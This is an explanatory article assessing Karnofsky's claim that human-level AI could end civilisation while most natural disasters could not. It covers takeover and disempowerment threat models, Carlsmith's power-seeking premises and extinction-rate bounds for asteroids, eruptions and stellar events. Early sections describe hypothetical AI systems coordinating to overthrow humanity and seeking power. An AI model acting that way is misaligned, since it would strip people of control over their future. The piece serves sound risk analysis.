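# Human-level AI compared with natural disasters and other threats to civilisation

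## The argument and its terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly any intellectual task that a remote worker can do on a computer. People who study threats to humanity's survival compare it with asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war, and ask which could permanently end human civilisation and which could only set it back. One answer is that very few things could end it, including human-level AI but not most natural disasters.

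Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave this answer in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, in the post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Most of the post works through a hypothetical. Suppose that humans, for some odd reason, kept building AI systems that coordinated with each other to overthrow humanity: Karnofsky argues that the AI systems could win. He means defeat literally, in the sense that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he sets aside the question of why they would want to. The comparison with other threats comes near the end, in a short passage under the heading "Risks like this don't come along every day". Karnofsky does not number its steps, but they come to this:

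1. Natural events that end civilisation are rare, because civilisation has lasted for thousands of years.
2. Civilisation is powerful and robust.
3. What could overcome it is something with the same basic abilities as humans that can outnumber and out-resource them.
4. There are few candidates for that role.
5. Human-level AI is one.

He concludes that people should feel very nervous about AI even before they consider whether AI systems would ever attack. Earlier in the post, he argues that the burden of proof shifts. If people are about to create something that could end civilisation if it tried, they should stop asking why it would be dangerous and ask "Why wouldn't it be?" In a footnote, he adds the condition that the reader already accepts that AI able to do most of what humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century.

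Karnofsky restricts the argument to the end of civilisation "for good" because of how he thinks people should spend their effort. He regards mass unemployment and AI-written propaganda as real concerns, but if they were the largest ones he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. Predictions about technology often fail and preparation for them is easily wasted, so he thinks a speculative threat deserves attention when it could matter for billions of years.

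### What it means to end civilisation for good

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly each person is affected) and probability. An existential risk has the widest scope and the highest intensity, with a bad outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not anyone dies.

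In *The Precipice* (2020), the book that Karnofsky cites on natural disasters, Toby Ord distinguishes three forms of such a catastrophe: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world in which civilisation survives but is permanently trapped in a terrible form.

Extinction, the world without humans, is hard to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of places people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. A large enough asteroid might cause extinction. The one that struck 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across, and a similar impact today could kill everyone, although some scholars ÓhÉigeartaigh cites think a few populations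 would survive.

Civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of organised society, from which survivors may or may not recover. Historians and archaeologists use "collapse" more loosely. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo explain in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that researchers often mean a simplification in which hierarchies flatten or systems of government break up, and that the Maya, a standard example, could equally be called an example of resilience and transformation. Collapse of that kind is regional, and people live through it. A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never returns.

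Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. After an AI takeover, power stations, farms and laboratories might keep working, but AI systems would decide what they were for. Elsewhere on Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this with the position of other animals in a world that humans run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three mechanisms from earlier work by Adam Bales, none of which requires a war: AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or come to play the key role in settling humanity's future (disenfranchisement). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control in small steps, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. That case falls outside Karnofsky's argument, which concerns an attack.

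Evidence about one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much weaker than showing it could cause extinction, and that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument. Likewise, a reason to doubt extinction may not be a reason to doubt the other outcomes. People are spread across continents and live in very different conditions, which makes it difficult for a single disaster to kill them all but gives them little protection against losing control of their governments and armies.

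Not everyone agrees that disempowerment is always a catastrophe. Greaves holds that the replacement of humans by another kind of entity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors share the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Karnofsky expects a worse result by default, in which the world is run for whatever goals the AI systems happen to have, and those goals might have nothing to do with what humans value. Greaves also observes that someone who lived just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would be permanent, and the same is true of a takeover by AI.

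Given these distinctions, Karnofsky means different things by the end of civilisation when he writes about asteroids and about AI. An asteroid would end civilisation by destroying it, whereas with AI it may end because control of it passes to others. The two belong in one comparison only because both would be permanent, which is why existential catastrophe is used as the common measure.

### Planners and rival sets

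The abilities Karnofsky has in mind are "making plans, developing its own technology". A planner here is an agent that foresees responses, chooses among actions to reach a goal and can develop new technology. Humans fit this definition, unlike asteroids. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a similar notion a year earlier in his own argument about AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes systems that pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans based on models of the world. Carlsmith also requires strategic awareness, meaning that these models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

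Karnofsky is concerned about a rival set, meaning many planners that act together against humanity as a whole. Their numbers and resources matter because a single planner with human abilities is no threat to civilisation, which contains billions of them. His own example is a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. An invading army is not a rival set, because it fights for one part of humanity against another.

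Karnofsky uses "human-level AI" to mean a system with no body and no abilities far beyond those of a person. An older argument concerns superintelligence, a system so much more capable than any human that it could out-think all opposition. Karnofsky thinks the older argument has force, but that systems with ordinary human ability would also be dangerous if there were enough of them. He estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for a year.

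### Rarity, probability and capacity

Karnofsky's remark that "risks like this don't come along every day" could be read as a claim about rarity (few threats of this kind exist), probability (one of them will strike) or capacity (one of them could succeed if it tried). Karnofsky argues for rarity and capacity, but gives no estimate in the passage of how likely an AI takeover is.

A threat can be on the very short list of those able to defeat humanity and still have a tiny probability, so the shortness of the list does not indicate how likely any threat on it is. Alien invasion is an example. Aliens able to reach Earth in force could presumably defeat humanity, and Karnofsky mentions them in a footnote to his remark that there are few candidates. He also calls an invasion unlikely, if only because there is no evidence of one in millions of years.

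Capacity can be uncertain. Before the first atomic detonation, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that the bomb had no capacity to do this. Bostrom still counts the detonation as the first human-made existential risk, because risk in his sense depends on what people know at the time, and they could not yet rule out ignition.

The argument also uses "rare" in two senses. Natural events that end civilisation are rare in that they seldom happen, while rivals with human abilities are rare in that few kinds exist. A long record of survival is evidence of how often natural disasters strike, but not of how many kinds of rival people might one day build.

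An argument for probability has to contain a good deal more. Carlsmith breaks his into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and have strategic awareness.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
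4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with severe effects.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true, so the overall estimate is a product:

P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

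Carlsmith put the probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Karnofsky's argument is mainly about whether an attempt by AI systems to take power could grow until it defeated everyone. He leaves aside how hard it is to build AI systems without such aims, and whether systems with such aims would act on them. Someone could therefore accept everything he writes about AI systems' capacity to take power and still reach a low overall probability.

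The difference matters for interpreting an older remark by Bostrom, who in 2002 called the chance that a population of roughly human-equivalent robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small". Whether this contradicts Karnofsky's scenario depends on Bostrom's reason, which he does not give there. They could both be right if Bostrom thought that such robots would never fight, but they disagree about capacity if he thought that the robots would fight and lose. In either case, extermination in a conventional war is a narrower outcome than the defeat that Karnofsky describes.

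### What the premises require

The premise about natural disasters holds only if the survival record is sound evidence about the underlying hazards. The record must be long enough to reveal a serious danger, and it must not be misleading merely because only survivors can consult it. It must also be a record of the right thing. Karnofsky appeals to the thousands of years that civilisation has lasted, whereas the better-known calculation concerns the species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed and conclude that the yearly probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000.

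Karnofsky cites the last century or so as evidence that civilisation is robust, since full-scale world wars and dramatic changes in communication, ways of life and values did not seem to bring it very close to collapse. The inference works if future shocks resemble these past ones, and if people would have recognised a narrow escape.

Karnofsky argues that civilisation is robust and "accordingly" that the "really scary" threat is something with human abilities and greater numbers. He does not claim that nothing else could end civilisation, but human-level AI stands out only if most other dangers could not, and the passage compares it only with natural disasters. The argument needs to account for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which are neither natural hazards nor agents that can plan. It also requires that superior numbers and resources would be enough to defeat humans, who start with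 control of the territory, the weapons and the power switches.

The claim that there are few candidates requires a definition of "candidate" chosen before considering AI, because one chosen afterwards may simply be fitted to AI. The condition that a rival oppose humanity as a whole excludes many cases. Without it, every empire that overran a weaker neighbour could qualify.

The premise that human-level AI belongs in the class combines several claims. Someone has to build it, and the copies have to become numerous enough to match humanity. They then need money, hardware and a place where humans cannot switch them off. Finally, they have to take one side, even though their owners are rival companies and governments that put them to different uses. Karnofsky gives reasons for the claims about numbers, resources and shutdown. He mostly builds coordination into his hypothetical, and a footnote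 adds that AI systems would have many ways to communicate.

The remaining step is from "it could" to "we should be very worried". Karnofsky defends it by pointing out that people do not generally live with things that could end civilisation if those things tried. One might add that people therefore have no experience of doing so safely. A critic can accept that AI has this capacity but reject the step, because worry should follow probability. The question Karnofsky postpones, whether AI systems would come to have such aims and act on them, would then have to be answered first.

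## What humanity's survival shows about natural hazards

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot calculate its extinction rate from past extinctions. One alternative is to list the natural hazards, estimate how often each occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone when it does, and add up the results. Another is to use how long humans have survived to estimate how high the total risk could have been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the second approach and used the frequencies of known hazards as a check. Their calculation is relevant to Karnofsky's first premise, although it covers only extinction.

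### Deriving the bound

Suppose that natural events have the same small probability, m, of wiping out humanity in every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − m)^t. When m is small, this is almost the same as

P(surviving t years) = e^(−mt)

where e is about 2.718. Real risks go up and down, but the fossil histories of a wide variety of species and larger groups fit a constant rate fairly well.

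The higher the rate, the less probable a long survival record becomes. The oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so take t as 200,000 years and try three rates:

- At 1 in 20,000 a year, mt is 10 and the chance of lasting this long is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.
- At 1 in 200,000 a year, mt is 1 and the chance is 37%.
- At 1 in 2 million a year, mt is 0.1 and the chance is 90%.

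Survival is strong evidence against the first rate but barely helps distinguish the second from the third. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk but does not estimate its size.

To decide where the bound should lie, the paper uses relative likelihood, which is how well a supposed extinction rate predicts the survival that people observe, compared with a rate close to zero. The comparison rate is 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would have a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Dividing by 0.998 changes almost nothing, so the relative likelihood L of a rate m is very nearly e^(−mt). Solving for m gives

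m = ln(1/L) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a relative likelihood of one in ten, m = ln(10)/200,000 = 2.303/200,000, which is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. For a relative likelihood of one in a million, m = 13.8/200,000, which is 0.000069. That is about 1 in 14,500 a year, and the paper rounds it to 1 in 14,000. The paper claims modest confidence that the true rate is below the first figure and near certainty that it is below the second, so they appear here as the likely bound and the near-certain bound.

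The risk over a century is 1 − e^(−100m), which for rates this small is practically 100 times the yearly risk. The same formula gives bounds for longer survival records:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Likely bound, per year | Likely bound, per century | Near-certain bound, per year | Near-certain bound, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 145 |
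| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 42,600 | 1 in 430 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 1,450 |

On the shortest record, then, the risk of natural extinction is probably below about 0.1% a century and almost certainly below 0.7%.

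### How far to trust the figures

A relative likelihood of one in ten measures how far the survival record should move someone's opinion, and does not by itself mean a 10% probability that the true rate is that high. Someone who considered a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 and a risk near zero equally plausible should now favour the near-zero risk by ten to one. This is moderate evidence, and someone with good independent reasons to expect a dangerous world could reasonably remain unconvinced. The evidence for the near-certain bound is much stronger. Even someone who began by favouring a yearly risk of 1 in 14,500 by a thousand to one should end up a thousand to one against it.

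The two quantities are equal under one starting assumption, that every yearly rate is equally plausible beforehand. The probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 is then 10%, and the probability that it exceeds 1 in 14,500 is one in a million. The assumption is convenient and somewhat arbitrary, but it explains why people often quote the bounds as though they were ordinary probabilities.

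The choice of fossil record affects the bound more than dating error does. The date of the Moroccan fossils is uncertain by 34,000 years, which shifts the bound by only about a tenth. Their braincase looks more primitive than that of living people, so it is debatable whether to count them. Using the whole genus makes the bound ten times tighter than using the Ethiopian fossils, but this step is more open to question because the genus survives as long as any one of its species does. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out without interrupting the genus's two-million-year record, so the genus could last this long even if each species in it had a fairly high extinction rate.

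The genus figure applies to *Homo sapiens* only if the species is at least as hard to wipe out as the genus was. This is plausible for a species that numbers in the billions and lives on every continent, but it is an extra assumption that the 200,000-year record does not require. Whichever record is used, there may also be an observer selection effect, because only survivors can do the calculation.

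### Unknown hazards and new ones

A list of hazards can include only what its compilers know about. A century ago nobody could have put gamma-ray bursts on it, because astronomers had not yet detected any. The survival record has no such gap, since an unknown hazard would have killed people just as effectively as a known one. In mathematical terms, the rates of independent hazards add up:

m = m(asteroids) + m(eruptions) + … + m(unknown)

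The total natural extinction rate is the sum of the rates from each hazard, and none of those can be negative, so a limit on the total also limits the rate from each hazard, including any not yet discovered. If an undiscovered natural process had posed a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year for 200,000 years, humans would almost certainly not have survived.

Humanity's survival can limit estimates of the risk only from dangers that were present throughout the record. If a hazard began 200 years ago and has carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year since, the chance of surviving until now is e^(−0.2), or 82%, so our survival is very weak evidence about the size of that risk. Extending the record back another million years would not help, because the hazard did not exist then. If a risk varies over time, the bound applies to the average annual risk over the whole period,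 and a long quiet stretch can hide a recent rise. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore restrict the bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes nuclear weapons and every other human-made threat.

If technology, larger populations and a wider geographic range have made people safer from famine or cold than their ancestors were, the true rate today is below the average and the upper bound still holds. A few natural risks are rising, however. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Nobody could infer this danger from the past 200,000 years, but it is too slow to matter for this comparison.

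The difficult cases are old hazards that modern conditions have made worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread around the world by air travel. The bound is still useful in these cases because it shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk. Someone who claims that natural disease now carries a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 must hold that modern life has multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using the near-certain bound for the species, or by at least 870, using the likely bound for the genus. If modern life has more than doubled a risk, most of that risk comes from human activity and belongs with the human-made threats.

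ÓhÉigeartaigh puts natural pandemics among the human-linked threats because the way people live and travel does so much to spread them. He knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause human extinction. Infectious disease did contribute to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but to cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and either be extremely lethal or leave nearly everyone infertile. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the 2019 bound does not account for how old threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. The warning is fair, and it matters more for collapse than for extinction.

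### How often natural hazards strike

A known hazard could show that the bound is wrong. If some event certain to kill everyone happened every 5,000 years, people could not have lasted for 200,000. The rate at which a hazard causes extinction is its frequency, f, multiplied by the probability p that one such event kills everyone, and this product has to stay below the bound:

f × p ≤ m

Frequent events are therefore consistent with humanity's long survival only if most of them leave survivors. The average intervals below come from the 2019 paper and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, except the one for asteroids over 140 metres. The last column is calculated as if each event's probability were the same in every century.

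| Event | Average interval | Chance in an average century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000 years | 1 in 110 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, newer estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt | 20–32 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 320,000 |
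| Supernova close enough to harm life | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst close enough to harm life | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

### Asteroids

The blast from even a very large asteroid destroys only part of the planet. To kill people on other continents, the impact has to cut off their food. A big enough impact throws dust and sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere, where they spread around the world and block sunlight. Plants and plankton stop growing, the animals that feed on them die, and people starve once their food stores run out. Toon and colleagues, whose 1997 work the 2019 paper cites, estimated that impacts large enough to disrupt photosynthesis significantly happen about once every 15 million years.

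A smaller impact raises less dust, so the sky dims less and clears sooner. Harvests might still fail for a season or more in many countries, and the death toll could be enormous, but people with stored food, fisheries or a milder local climate would have a good chance of surviving until crops grew again. Some researchers think an asteroid about one kilometre across is below the threshold for a global catastrophe. Others are less confident. Baum proposes treating any asteroid above 100 metres as a potential global catastrophe, because nobody knows how well modern societies would cope. He is concerned that societies could collapse, although an asteroid of that size has no known way of killing everyone directly.

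We can test this reasoning on the smallest asteroids in the table. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes a simulation of five million near-Earth objects, three of which hit Earth. Scaling up to the real population gave one impact by an object over 140 metres about every 11,000 years. With so few hits the figure is uncertain (two would have given roughly 17,000 years, and four roughly 8,000), but it is close to estimates that go back to the 1950s. If every such impact were fatal to humanity, an interval of 11,000 years would be shorter than even the near-certain bound allows. *Homo sapiens* has presumably lived through about 18 of these impacts. They do regional damage, so their estimated frequency is consistent with the species' survival.

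Asteroids at least one kilometre across hit Earth about once every 500,000 years. If every such impact caused extinction, the risk would be within the bounds for our species but above the likely bound for our genus, which is 1 in 870,000 per year. Early humans would have lived through about four of these impacts in two million years. If only asteroids above five kilometres can cause extinction, the risk is within the bound for the genus too.

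Long-run averages matter less once astronomers know where the asteroids are. An asteroid whose orbit will keep it clear of Earth for the next hundred years adds nothing to the risk over that period, however often asteroids of its size have struck in the past. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids larger than one kilometre and estimates that 50 remain to be found, so surveys have located about 95% of them. The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes passed 40,000 that November, when heise online's *Planetary Defense* put the count above one kilometre at 877. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) says that none of the known objects is cause for concern for the foreseeable future. New discoveries are mostly small. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports 3,398 finds since the start of 2025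 and describes large undiscovered objects as increasingly rare.

In an average century, the chance of an impact by an asteroid of one kilometre or more is 1 in 5,000. If about 5% of these asteroids remain unfound and the rest will miss, the chance for the coming century falls to about 1 in 90,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes a similar figure, 1 in 120,000, from *The Precipice*. Most of those impacts would leave survivors, so the risk of extinction is lower still. This estimate does not apply to objects from outside the solar system, because surveys of near-Earth orbits cannot list them in advance.

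Progress with smaller asteroids is slower. In 2005 the US Congress set NASA a goal to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) records that NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45% by April 2025. The August count was 11,373, with around 14,000 still to find.

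Two telescopes should find many of the missing asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its ten-year survey of the sky on 29 June 2026, and The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory* reports that astronomers expect to know 70% of these asteroids as a result. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to complete the search, in 2028. Defence also requires a way to deflect an asteroid once it is found. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos by crashing a spacecraft into it, but according to officials quoted by The Washington Times (2026), there is currently no means of deflecting a dangerous one. The thousands of asteroids still undiscovered could each devastate a city or a region, but they add almost nothing to the risk of extinction.

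### Volcanic eruptions

A supervolcanic eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Lava and ash kill people nearby, but the worldwide danger again comes from lost sunlight. Sulphur gases rise into the stratosphere and form a haze of fine droplets that reflects sunlight into space. Temperatures fall and harvests fail far from the volcano, which researchers call a volcanic winter.

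Estimates of how often such eruptions happen differ by a factor of about 65. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer calculated an interval of 1.1 million years in 2004, while Rougier and colleagues calculated 17,000 years in 2018. The shorter interval equals a rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is just under Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' near-certain limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ but about five times their likely limit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. They write that it exceeds the near-certain limit, which appears to be a slip.

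The slip makes little difference, because the mismatch with the likely bound remains, and the explanation is that most of these eruptions leave survivors. By the inequality above, if eruptions come every 17,000 years and the extinction rate is below 1 in 87,000, then p is at most 17,000/87,000, so fewer than one eruption in five could cause extinction. With the likely bound for the genus, the figure drops to about one in fifty. On the older estimate of one eruption every 1.1 million years, the survival record sets no limit on p, since even the genus would have experienced only one or two. A higher frequency of eruptions therefore means that they will disrupt the world more often, but it is also evidence that people can survive them.

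There are also physical reasons to expect survivors. The haze settles out of the stratosphere within a few years, and the cooling is uneven, so some regions stay fit for growing or gathering food. Humans eat almost anything and live in nearly every climate. The category begins at 1,000 cubic kilometres, and most eruptions in it are closer to that size than to the largest. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Rougier and colleagues that the very largest, on the scale of the Toba eruption in Sumatra that people lived through 74,000 years ago, occur once every 60,000 to 6 million years, a range so wide that their frequency is largely unknown. He adds that volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could end the species.

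Flood basalts are outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists believe they played a significant part in three of the five greatest mass extinctions, including the one at the end of the Permian period. They kill through the gases released with the lava, which alter the climate and ocean chemistry for far longer than a haze of droplets can, so storing food until the sky clears would not be enough. But such a slow change might give people many generations to adapt, and nobody has tested how a technological species would fare. Flood basalts occur only once every 20 to 32 million years, so even if every one were fatal, they would fall well within the bound.

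### Stars, and the sum of the known hazards

Supernovae (exploding stars) and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from cosmic explosions) could harm life on Earth if they happened unusually close by, because they could strip away much of the ozone layer and let in ultraviolet light. The 2019 paper lists intervals of 100 million and 170 million years, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one of 250 to 500 million years for damaging stellar events in general. *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a hundredth of even the shortest interval, so the disagreement hardly matters. The rarest event on the paper's list is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would leave no survivors anywhere it reached. Its estimated interval is more than a billion years.

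The worst events on the list are asteroids of five kilometres or more, flood basalts, nearby supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and vacuum collapse. Their combined frequency, based on the 2019 paper's intervals, is about 1 in 4.7 million a year, or 1 in 47,000 a century. Even if every such event killed everyone, the extinction risk from them would be more than fifty times lower than the likely bound for the species and about five times lower than the one for the genus. This total excludes ordinary supervolcanic eruptions, which would raise it if even a small fraction of them killed everyone.

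The gap exists because a record of 200,000 years is too short to push the bound any lower, so it is not evidence of unknown hazards. Still, the survival record alone allows a natural risk of up to about 1 in 870 a century, and concluding that the risk is much smaller means also trusting the list of known hazards. For extinction, at least, the 1 in 870 bound is enough for Karnofsky's premise.

### How long other species last

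The extinction rates of other mammals offer a separate check because they do not depend on how long humans have survived. They are measured in extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that a typical species lasts about a million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect estimates for mammals that range from 0.023, based on family trees built from genetic data, to 1.8, the highest of the fossil-based medians. Critics have questioned the genetic method. The highest estimate amounts to a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year, which is well below the likely bound for *Homo sapiens* but somewhat above the one for the genus. An ordinary mammal's risk could therefore exceed the tightest bound in the paper, so accepting that bound requires believing that humans are safer than an ordinary mammal. Their large population, wide range and varied diet suggest that they are, although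 long generations and large bodies are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

Mass extinctions are a weaker check. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, or fewer than one every 100 million years. Including 13 lesser ones raises the rate to about one every 30 million years, so disasters severe enough to kill species worldwide are very rare. But these rates don't show how long any one species is likely to last, because many species die out between mass extinctions, through gradual changes in their surroundings or competition with other species.

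The closest comparison is with other hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant yearly extinction rate m, half of all species die out within ln(2)/m years, so these medians imply rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year. Both rates are below every bound in the table. They also overstate the danger from nature, because some of these species probably died out through competition with the ancestors of living people.

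## Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species. If natural disasters wiped out intelligent species once every ten thousand years on average, the few that escaped would look back on a past without a fatal disaster, just as a species in a very safe world would. The objection is that survivors therefore cannot tell from their record which kind of world they live in. Humanity might have survived its 200,000 years by luck, and we could then put little trust in the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year.

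This observer selection effect could also distort the frequencies of known hazards, because the geologists who count past eruptions are survivors too.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often the worst disasters happen. The "shadow" is the set of catastrophes that observers could never find in their own history, because any one of them would have prevented the observers from existing.

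In their example, an eruption on the scale of Toba has a probability P of 0.5 in each million years, and humans have a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving one. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth over one such period. On 500 of them there is no eruption and everyone survives. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11. The true probability is 1 in 2, so survivors who took their own planets' histories at face value would, on average, put it too low by a factor of 5.5. In general,

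P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

and dividing P by this gives the factor of underestimation, (1 − P + PQ)/Q. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor. If only one species in a hundred survived such an eruption, the factor would be about 50, and as Q approaches zero it grows without limit. The paper concludes that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković had presented an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

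According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects only hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, that are still uncertain, and whose frequency is estimated mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanic eruptions fit this description best. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and supernovae in other galaxies, and neither count depends on who survived here. Earth's crater record is more doubtful, because an impact by an object 100 kilometres across in the last million years would have left nobody to find the crater.

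### A bound from the date of Earth's formation

Some evidence is free of this bias because people would have been alive to see it either way. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) starts with other planets. If a natural process often turned planets into black holes, astronomers should see signs of it elsewhere, but every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

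This check does not work for one catastrophe, vacuum collapse (also called vacuum decay). It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached their own. The evidence used for this case is the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Earth's late formation is evidence that catastrophes are rare. Observers will always find that their planet has survived, however common catastrophes are, but they would be unlikely to find that it formed late if catastrophes were frequent. Habitable planets began to form billions of years before Earth did, and frequent catastrophes would destroy most regions of space early, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if a catastrophe struck each region once every billion years on average, the chance of a region lasting an extra four billion years would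 be e^(−4), or about 1 in 55. Observers on early planets would then outnumber those on an equal number of planets formed four billion years later by about 55 to 1.

To make this precise, let f(s) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time s after the Big Bang, and let D be the average interval between catastrophes. The share of observers whose planet formed at time s is then proportional to

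f(s) × e^(−s/D)

Nobody knows how long observers take to appear once a planet has formed, but the calculation does not require that number. If they take a time w, the region has to survive for s + w, and the probability of that is e^(−(s+w)/D) = e^(−s/D) × e^(−w/D). As long as w does not depend on when the planet formed, the second factor is the same for early and late planets and cancels out.

Using a published model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom find that if such catastrophes happened once every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later. The share would be 1% if the average interval were 1.6 billion years, and 0.1% if it were 1.1 billion. They conclude that such catastrophes happen less than about once every billion years. Different assumptions could shift the result somewhat, but not enough to make the risk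 noticeable on a human timescale.

The bound also applies to one human-made risk. Some people feared that particle accelerators could trigger vacuum decay or create a black hole that would consume the Earth. According to a safety report for an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions in nature at least 1,000 times as often, so the annual risk from accelerators should be below one in a trillion.

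The bound is less useful for the comparison with AI than its size suggests, because it covers only events that permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. An asteroid that killed every human but spared the bacteria would not count, and neither would nuclear war or an engineered disease. We can therefore learn little from it about the eruptions and impacts that are the most likely natural causes of human extinction.

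### How long observers take to appear

To address the bias in the human record, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, perhaps language, writing or science, before anyone could date fossils and calculate extinction rates. They then ask how well each extinction rate predicts a 200,000-year record among species that passed the step before dying out. The answer depends on what determines when a species passes the step.

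In the simplest version, the step happens at random, with the same small probability every year. If it usually comes quickly, the bias is negligible. With an average wait of 20,000 years, the near-certain bound moves only from 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 13,700. If the wait is far longer than 200,000 years, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate m after t years approaches

(1 + mt) × e^(−mt)

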